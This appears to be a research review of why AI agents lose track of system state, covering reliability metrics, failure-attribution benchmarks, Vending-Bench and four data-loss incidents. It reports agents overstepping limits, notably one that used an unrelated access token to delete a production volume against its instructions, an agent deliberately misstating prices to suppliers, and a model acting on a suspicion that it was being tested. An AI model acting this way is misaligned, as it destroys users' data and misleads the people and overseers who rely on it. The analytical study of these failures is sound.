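All of these models are now out of date. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, without written reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, whereas an earlier study had predicted a horizon of only about 7 minutes by 2028. It also did far better than earlier models on tasks that require a series of dependent steps, such as chained look-ups. Newer models can therefore do much more without written reasoning, though the test did not examine how they respond to their own mistakes. The commercial models from September 2026 still did no better than chance in StateBench after several hundred dependent changes.

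### Errors that the agent repairs

The formula pⁿ is too optimistic if errors breed further errors, and too pessimistic if the agent can repair them. Suppose that a correct record of the state becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong record becomes correct again with probability r. The chance that the record is correct after n steps is

r / (e + r) + e / (e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

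If e is 1% and n is 100, the chance without any repair is 37%. In the log-file example, a second miscount cancels the first, so r is also 1% and the chance rises to 57%. If the agent also displays the lock's value about once every five steps, r is roughly 20% and the chance is 95%, where it stays however long the task lasts.

But some errors cannot be undone. If one error in ten is irreversible and the agent repairs the others at the same rate as before, it has an 87% chance of being on track after 100 steps and a 37% chance after 1,000. Over a long task, irreversible errors reduce reliability the most, even if they are a small share of the total.

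An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. METR describes its typical long task as debugging, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but it may miss a command's side effect. In *EnvSimBench*, many of the models' wrong predictions about the state came with exactly the right reply text. Sinha and colleagues' measure of success ends a run at the first mistake, so it gives no credit for repair. Their horizons may therefore be too short for tasks in which mistakes are visible and easy to undo.

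### Succeeding every time

Average success does not reveal whether an agent can repeat what it has done. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If p_i is its chance of success on task i, and there are T tasks,

pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ p_iᵏ.

The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. An airline needs to measure its agent with pass^k, because every customer with the same request should get the right result.

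Two agents can both average 75% success in different ways. Agent A might have a 75% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 50% chance on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 0.75⁴ = 32% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 53% |
| pass@4 | 99.6% | 96.9% |

Agent A looks slightly better than agent B if one success is enough, and much worse if every attempt must succeed. An agent with an average success rate of 75% can have a pass^4 anywhere from 32%, if it is equally likely to succeed on every task, to 75%, if it always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B's owner can also test which half of the tasks it does reliably and give it only those, but this wouldn't work for agent A, which has no reliable half.

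GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeded half the time on that third, its pass^4 (the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task) across all the tasks near its horizon would be about 35%, compared with 6% for an agent with an even chance on every task.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

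Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time. For outcomes, with p̂_t as the share of successful runs on task t, the score is

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many runs, agent A would score 0.25 and agent B 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which raises the scores of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run averages 0.2 rather than 0. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it uses.

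Robustness is whether performance survives a change in conditions:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1).

The changes are tool failures, different data formats and reworded instructions.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. With c_i as its stated confidence and y_i as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main score is

P = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (c_i − y_i)².

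Two further metrics measure whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows:

S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare catastrophes. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of its tasks would still have a safety score of 0.99.

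The study covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a predecessor of τ²-Bench. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low even in the newest models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

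Models did better on other dimensions. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was more realistic. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many still did worse when the instructions were simply reworded. Agents can evidently recover from some problems, at least when they get an error message.

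Results varied between runs even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Rounding and server load can still change a model's output at temperature zero, although Sinha and colleagues had assumed that pass^k would then equal the success rate of a single attempt.

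The comparison with accuracy rests on only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and stronger models have appeared since the study. The 26 airline tasks are few enough that chance could affect the results. The predictability score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.95, although neither agent's stated confidence helps predict which tasks it will fail.

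### What these measures reveal about a lost state

None of the twelve metrics compares what an agent believes about the state with the true state, so they can detect that an agent has lost track only through the effects on its results. If an agent miscounts the toggles of a lock in some runs but not in others, both outcome consistency and pass^k will be low. An agent that always assumes a lock still has its initial value will fail every time on a file whose lock has changed, and so receive a perfect score for consistency. Its pass^k will be zero, which shows that it failed but doesn't identify the cause.

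Consistent actions can be a bad sign. If the lock toggles at different moments in different runs, a good agent should act differently from run to run, and one that issues the same commands each time is probably ignoring the changes. An extra command to check the lock would also lower the score.

The robustness tests come closer to measuring state tracking, but they change the form of the data, the wording of the request or the availability of a tool, not a value the agent has already read. It would be more revealing to report a timeout on a command that had actually moved a file, because the agent would have to check whether the file had moved before trying again.

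An agent that has lost track of the state without noticing will be as confident when it fails as when it succeeds, so its stated confidence can reveal the problem. But an agent that misunderstands its instructions will show the same pattern. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed. They classify trust in outdated memory as a fault in the agent's operating loop, and recommend recording where each stored item came from and what authority it has.

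Safety metrics would detect an attempt to move a locked file if the rules forbid it and the judging model has information that the file was locked. They would not detect an agent wrongly leaving an unlocked file in place. In the τ-bench results, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which could come from an outdated price or bad arithmetic.

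## Where do agents go wrong in browsers, tool-based tasks and robots?

An agent may issue a wrong refund because it used an outdated price or because it got the arithmetic wrong. Outsiders usually can't examine the internals of commercial models, so researchers have to infer the cause from what the agent saw and did before the refund.

An agent can fail to gather a fact, work out the state or choose the right action. It can also choose the right action and carry it out badly. Execution hardly matters in a file system, where an action is one line of text, but in a browser the agent has to click the right spot, and a robot has to grip an object without dropping it.

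To find the point of failure, researchers log the true state at every step, compare a failed run with a successful one that passed through the same state, or have people or a model read the record of a run and label the error. They can also test a cause directly, which the other methods don't do, by supplying whatever the agent seemed to lack and checking whether it then succeeds.

### The true state behind a web page

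The record of a run on an ordinary website is a list of clicks and keystrokes, and someone has to work out what each one did. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoided this problem by building WebStep, a set of ten websites that each run on a Markov decision process. Each click moves the process to its next state, and the site draws the new page from that state. The benchmark can therefore log the exact state at every step. A state consists of the agent's position (the page, search settings and open windows) and the facts that the site has displayed so far.

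WebStep has 1,800 tasks, each with exactly one correct target. Many include "hard negatives", which look the same as the target in a list but differ in a detail, such as the seller, that appears only on the item's own page. In one task, the agent has to find Finley Clark's message and react to it with a fire emoji. An agent called Fara never found the message, while another, GUI-Owl, found it but chose the wrong emoji, and an ordinary benchmark would give both a score of zero.

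To separate such cases, Chung and colleagues look at the items v₁, …, v_k whose pages the agent opened before its first commit, the action meant to complete the task. Exploration succeeds if the last of these items, v_k, is the target. Execution success is the share of these runs that end in overall success. The overall success rate is then roughly

P(success) ≈ P(exploration succeeds) × P(success | exploration succeeds).

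The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Agent | Overall | Exploration | Execution | Relevant facts seen | Failures with failed exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 82% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 86% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 79% |
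| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% | 61% |
| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 61% |

The three small agents, UI-TARS, GUI-Owl and Fara, have similar overall scores but different weaknesses. UI-TARS chose the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was worse at finishing the task. Fara took the fewest steps of the three and saw the fewest facts. For every agent, most failures came before the final action, though the share was smaller for the two strongest agents. When the number of hard negatives (distractors) rose from one to three, those two lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the others lost 26% to 49%.

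An agent can fail at exploration even after seeing the facts it needs, for example if it opens the target's page, misreads the price and moves on to a distractor. The small agents saw more than three quarters of the relevant facts on average but settled on the target in less than half of their runs, so some of their failed exploration was probably misreading or poor judgment. An agent can also succeed at exploration by luck, if it opens the target's page first and chooses the target without comparing it with the alternatives.

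The sites change only when the agent acts, so no other customer can buy the last seat while the agent is reading. WebStep therefore tests whether agents find and use facts, but not whether they keep up with changes that others make.

### The last state two runs share

Because WebStep logs exact states, Chung and colleagues can line up a failed run and a successful run of the same task wherever they reach the same state. The last state they share before they diverge is the bifurcation point. Both agents could still have succeeded from there, because in a Markov decision process the earlier steps no longer matter. The two runs can diverge in three ways:

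- Wrong branch: the runs take different next steps, and neither step is a commit.
- Delayed commit: the successful agent finishes the task, while the other carries on.
- Premature commit: the failing agent finishes the task, while the successful one continues to look.

Suppose two agents are shopping for a bag from a particular seller, and each sees a list of two matching bags. One agent opens the second bag's page to check the seller. The other commits prematurely by buying the first bag.

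When agents took a wrong branch, their first different step was most often to open an item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl also often went wrong by using a filter (31%), while Fara and UI-TARS often started another search (30%). When agents delayed committing, OpenAI's agent mostly opened more items (64% of its extra actions) or searched again (32%), whereas 48% of Fara's and GUI-Owl's extra actions were moves between pages. When agents committed too early, they had mainly skipped opening items and moving to other pages. The small agents had also skipped a search in 10% to 16% of these cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents.

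The comparison identifies the step where the runs diverged, but not why the agent took it. The logged state includes what the site displayed, not what the agent noticed or remembered. The agent that bought the first bag might have misread the seller's name, forgotten that the seller mattered or stopped too soon. The failing agent might also have recovered after the runs diverged, so the divergence may not have caused the failure.

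*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a stricter test for systems of several cooperating agents. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a perfect action a′ and simulating everything after it again. The replacement turns failure into success if

Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1.

Several actions in one run can meet this condition. If an agent records the wrong value for a file's lock and later moves the locked file, correcting either action may save the run. Picking the earliest one as the cause is a convention. A language model can also act differently when a run is repeated with nothing changed, so a convincing test needs several repeats with and without the correction.

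### Giving the agent what it lacked

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that control a robot fail because they can't handle objects or because they don't find out what they need to know. The robot works in a simulated kitchen, where it may have to search closed drawers, read labels on the undersides of mugs, or roll a ball across a table to find out which leg is short. The model receives camera images, commands the robot's arm and base, and can make up to 200 decisions to finish the task and press a button.

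Six general-purpose models from autumn 2026 each attempted 500 episodes. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate, 23.8%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues then tested three of the models on single skills, such as opening a drawer or turning a cube, and gave them all the information they would otherwise have had to find. They also classified the causes of failure in the full tasks.

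| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on full tasks | 23.2% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Success on single skills | 80% | 81% | 72% |
| Failures from missing evidence | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Failures from a wrong decision | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failures of physical execution | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Failures from side effects | 13% | 7% | 12% |

The skill scores alone don't rule out clumsiness as the main problem, because a task that needs three skills in a row, each with an 80% success rate, would succeed only 51% of the time without retries. The classification gives more direct evidence. Fixed rules compared each unmet requirement with the simulator's record and labeled the first error the agent had not repaired. In 23% to 25% of all failures, an object stayed inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that the agent never opened, though it had usually seen the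 hiding place at least five times.

A controlled change to the tasks supports this result. When some objects were out of view or under a cover at the start, success fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, and all the additional failures were due to missing evidence.

Slow handling may still explain part of the missing evidence. In the tasks with closed compartments, the three models needed 10 to 26 decisions on average to open one, so a slow agent can run low on decisions before it reaches the last drawer. GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of decisions in 22% of its episodes. Opus 5.5 gave up in almost half of its episodes, typically with only 24 decisions left. An unopened drawer counts as missing evidence under the rules, even if the agent would have opened it with more decisions.

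One task comes close to a test of state tracking. A chain of sliding bolts holds a box shut, and when a cover hides which bolt blocks which, the agent has to learn the order by trying them. On boxes of matching difficulty, the cover made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 94% of the time without it and 96% with it. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%. In 12 of its 26 failures, it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan, although the first failed pull had shown that the bolt was blocked.

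*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used isolated tests on office tasks. One agent collected all the handling times for a set of customer cases but calculated the wrong average. When given only the list of times and asked for the average, the model consistently got it right. The researchers attribute the original error to distraction from the rest of the context. But the short prompt also told the model which calculation to do, so the agent's difficulty may have been in choosing the operation. Li, Krishnan and Padman similarly found that models can read facts correctly and choose correctly from given facts, yet fail when they have to do both.

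Giving an agent something it lacks can also reveal an unexpected cause of its failure. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to use for testing new candidates or re-testing promising ones. Three models used most of their measurements on re-tests. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, and two of them then made much better final choices on real protein data. Those models had apparently run short of new candidates to try.

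If an environment is simple enough to solve exactly, a calculation can replace the second run. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) asks how much an agent could have earned by making the best use of everything it had discovered. If R* is the highest possible reward, R_known the highest reward available from what the agent discovered, and R the reward it earned, then

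R* − R = (R* − R_known) + (R_known − R).

The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration, and the second is the loss from poor use of what the agent found. If an agent could have earned 10 points, found opportunities worth 7 and earned 4, it lost 3 points to poor exploration and 3 to poor use of what it found.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures both kinds of error from the agent's actions alone. The agent sees only part of a grid map and doesn't know the order in which it must complete the subtasks. Even the best models had trouble, and different models failed in different ways. Reasoning models did better, and small changes to the program around the model greatly reduced both kinds of error. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse on every task than simple strategies that explore first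 and then use the best option they found. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, often made most of its remaining attempts in the first good region it found.

### Human and model judges

Most realistic tasks have neither an exact state log nor a known best strategy, so people or models have to read the record of the run. Song and colleagues did this for 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, all from 2025. They divided each task into subtasks and labeled the first one that failed. For example, a request to move a booking to the cheapest flight becomes four subtasks: look up the customer, look up the bookings, find the cheapest flight and change the booking. The table groups their counts for GPT-4.1.

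| First failure | Airline | Retail | File system | Customer records | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of its position | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not find information | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Misused information it had | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In most failures on the airline and retail tasks, the agent already had the relevant information but miscalculated or misapplied the company's rules. Such mistakes account for 67% of the airline failures and 55% of the retail failures by these counts, but 75% and 88% according to the paper's text.

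The file-system failures in the first row are the clearest cases of lost state. The agent was wrong about which folder it was in, so it ran commands in the wrong place. Its own earlier commands had determined the folder, so this is state drift in the strict sense. These errors made up 23% of file-system failures for GPT-4.1, 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and 10% for o3.

Labeling only the first failure can hide later ones. In the medical tasks, a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often didn't notice. Song and colleagues made several changes to the tools, including a message stating how many records remained. The ten failures to find information disappeared, but four runs then used up their tokens and one broke a rule, so total failures fell only from 11 to 5. Fixing one type of failure can therefore reduce the total by less than the number of failures given that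 label.

*TRAIL* (2025) avoids choosing a single cause by marking every error. Its annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs, or 5.7 per run.

Large studies use a language model to judge why agents failed. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They made tasks longer by adding steps or combining tasks, and success dropped sharply beyond a certain length. They then had a model assign failed runs to seven categories, with more than one allowed per run. They attribute 72.5% of failures to errors that arise as the agent works, such as bad plans and misread instructions, and 27.5% to limits in the agent's design, in which they include limited memory, forgetting and false assumptions.

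These proportions depend on the judge's labels. Wang and colleagues checked the judge on 40 failed runs, where its agreement with one human annotator was κ = 0.84. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at κ = 0.61. The judge's labels therefore follow one person's reading of the categories, and another expert might not accept them.

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyzes about 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, on four benchmarks. It divides failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome, and links each type to skills such as state tracking, self-correction and following policies.

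### How the categories compare

The table sorts the categories by the point at which a run fails. The placement is approximate because the studies defined their categories for different purposes.

| Study | Gathering facts | Working out the state | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | failed exploration | failed exploration | failed exploration or execution | failed execution |
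| Song and colleagues | did not find information | lost position, misprocessed tool output | broken rule, ignored instruction | – |
| Wang and colleagues | unnoticed change | false assumption, forgetting, memory limit | planning or instruction error | – |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | – | monitoring, outcome evaluation | action–plan failure | – |
| Liu and colleagues | missing evidence | wrong decision | wrong decision | execution failure, side effect |

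The second column is the least reliable. Song and colleagues have a separate category for losing track of the state, but it covers only the agent's position in its environment. Most of the other categories in the column mix state-tracking failures with other kinds of error. RoboQuest counts evidence as observed if it appears in at least one camera image the model received. It therefore records a wrong decision both when the model misreads the label on a mug and when it reads the label correctly but then ignores it. The program also deletes all but the two latest sets of images, so a wrong decision may come from something the model saw earlier but did not write down.

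Even the word "execution" means different things in different studies. In WebStep, choosing the wrong emoji is an execution failure, although the agent may have misunderstood the instruction. In RoboQuest, execution failures are physical mistakes, such as a hand slipping off a drawer handle. Some categories don't fit any column. An agent can run out of tokens because it searches too much, executes the task slowly or uses a tool that returns too much text. Wang and colleagues' category for accumulated errors describes how a mistake spreads, whatever its origin.

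Two other schemes separate some of these cases more clearly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has one category for essential information missing from the model's input and another for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. The second is close to a planning gap, as far as anyone can identify one from text. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026) covers agents that went ahead without information they should have obtained or asked for, and has a separate category for agents that had enough information but skipped a required step.

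### Agents, environments or labels?

The environment has a large effect on the kinds of failure. Song and colleagues labeled GPT-4.1's failures in all five domains by the same method, and missing information caused 10 of 11 failures with medical records but none of 11 in retail. This difference is largely due to one tool that returned incomplete records. The overall share of exploration failures varied much less across their three models, from 27% to 30%. The share of missing evidence in RoboQuest was also similar across the three models that Liu and colleagues analyzed, at 38% to 41%.

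Search and decision-making are the main obstacle only for models that can already handle the objects. Two smaller open models, Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, passed only 18% and 2% of RoboQuest's single-skill tests and solved none of the 60 full tasks they attempted, so their main problem was controlling the robot. A robot policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, which acts on the current images without memory, succeeded once in 500 episodes.

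Some apparent differences between agents may be due to chance. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a grid game in which the agent sees only its surroundings, some observations are wrong, hazards spread and the rules of movement change partway through. GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 won between 26% and 50% of games. Their ranking changed with the size of the grid, which the paper attributes to strategies that suit different conditions. But each figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 to 14 percentage points, and most of the differences in win rate behind the ranking changes are smaller than that.

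Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies label failures, but it is hard to say how much because each study labels its own runs. If an agent stops after the first page of a patient's records, Song and colleagues would call it a failure to find information. Another judge could reasonably call it a false assumption that the first page was complete, or a plan that lacked a necessary check. Labeling the same set of runs under every scheme would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

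### A simulated year of business

The runs described so far lasted at most a few hundred actions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, so the state can change without the agent doing anything. The agent can take notes and set reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end.

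Andon Labs published average balances for these models in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The last column shows each balance as a share of that figure.

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
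| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

All six models made a profit, though far less than they could have. The best ones kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, without any sign of decline. They also found better prices than the others, so negotiation explains part of the differences between models, and a lower balance doesn't mean that a model lost track of its stock.

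Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026, ranked only 12th. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model suspected throughout that it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it took this for a trap. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It was right about the test, so its poor result may reflect how it acted on that suspicion more than any confusion about the business.

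Results with real money are even harder to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, models started 15 real online businesses, and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent little on advertising and made no sales. The 77-hour run was too short to reveal much about long-term tracking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in a separate test on ordinary work tasks at a research organization, none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

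An agent's individual messages reveal more about how it tracks state than its final balance does. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models misremember prices "all the time". To separate mistakes from lies, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. Its reasoning included the calculation, so the misstatement was clearly deliberate.

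The test based on context alone is weaker. In another run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, 13 steps later, told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. Andon Labs counts this as a lie because the correct price was in the model's context. But an agent in state drift also acts on a wrong value when the right one is in its context, and the model could have confused the price it asked for with the price it paid. Repeating the run several times, with the correct price restated just before the model writes the email, would help separate the two explanations.

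## What has gone wrong when deployed agents misjudged the state of a system?

When an agent destroys data on a user's own computer, the public record is usually a post by the user, sometimes with part of the transcript, and a few articles based on that post. This is less complete than the record from Vending-Bench 2, which logs all of the model's input, so Andon Labs could check what the agent had paid for its sodas. Four cases of data loss on users' computers have enough detail to reconstruct. In each, the agent ran a command that would have done little or no harm if the system had been in the state the agent seems to have assumed.

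### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's own analysis of what happened. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

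The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Every file therefore received the same new name, and each one overwrote the one before. With three invented files and a folder called "new", the sequence looks like this:

| Command | What the agent assumed | What was on the disk |
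|---|---|---|
| Create folder "new" | an empty folder "new" | no folder "new" |
| Move a.txt to "new" | "new" contains a.txt | a.txt is now a file called "new" |
| Move b.txt to "new" | "new" contains a.txt and b.txt | the file "new" has b's text, and a's text is gone |
| Move c.txt to "new" | "new" contains all three | the file "new" has c's text, and a's and b's are gone |

Listing the parent folder after the first command, which Gupta calls a read-after-write check, would have shown that the new folder was missing. Checking after the first move would also have been in time, because that move only renames a file and the losses begin with the second. Narrower permissions would not have helped, because the agent needed permission to move files to do what Gupta had asked.

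Gupta noticed the problem only when looking for the new folder, and told the agent to undo its changes. The agent then tried to retrieve the files from a folder that had never existed, so its repair relied on the same false record as the original mistake.

It is less clear what the agent could see at the time. In the apology that anuraag2601 published in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent wrote that the first command had "likely failed silently". If so, its history contained no sign of the failure, and it needed another observation to detect it. If the command had printed an error message, the agent ignored or misread it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to what Gupta presents as the full transcript, which could settle the question.

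### A live database in place of a disposable one

A year later, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's production database, the live one that the site's users depend on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the agent reset the database on 28 July 2026 while repairing its structure.

The mechanism involves Prisma, a toolkit that records changes to a database's structure in a series of files called migrations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations in a second, disposable database to work out what the structure should be. Prisma wipes this "shadow database" at the start of each run without asking. It usually creates one automatically, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a database to use.

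The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset the live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the reset affected all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, and the site's users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated migrations folder that lacked two of the tables, so those two were lost completely.

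Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. If so, it made an error about the state, which it could have caught by comparing the address with that of the site's main database. But the agent may have known which database it was using and not known that the command would wipe it. That would be an error about what a command does, like the missed side effects in *EnvSimBench*. To avoid it, the agent would have needed Prisma's documentation, which warns that using one address for both databases might delete all the data.

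The developer had let the agent run commands on the live database without approval. Backups and copies of the data elsewhere made it possible to recover or rebuild most of the content. Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames the design of database tools more than the agents. Prisma has an interest in that view because its newest version has no shadow database. Still, a command that looks like a comparison but erases one of its inputs can clearly mislead people too.

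### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login credentials didn't match, and decided to solve this by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. The volume contained the production data. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the delete command directly to Railway.

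When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume, though it could have done either, or asked. The agent also broke its instructions, which forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. Nobody had told it to delete anything, so deleting a volume used only by staging would have broken the same rule, though it would have done less damage.

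Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both say that Railway carried out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation. The same deletion through Railway's website would have taken effect only after 48 hours.

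Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane believed that Railway had stored them on the deleted volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps backups at another site, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the customer got all the data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible, so Crane had to act on a mistaken belief about what still existed.

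### 48,218 files

The only source for the September 2026 case is one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim on 25 September and noted that the developer's Reddit post had since disappeared. A day later, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something": Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files) (Antipov, 2026) said that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss. The account is still detailed enough to be useful, and its figures are consistent with each other.

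InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock-option prices. The agent had eleven jobs and instructions to leave the original files alone. The first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first.

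The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project. The agent's script did not delete the junctions themselves. It went through them and deleted what it found on the other side:

| Files deleted | Number |
|---|---|
| In the old mirror, as intended | 7,332 |
| In the live project | 48,218 |
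| Total in the script's log | 55,550 |

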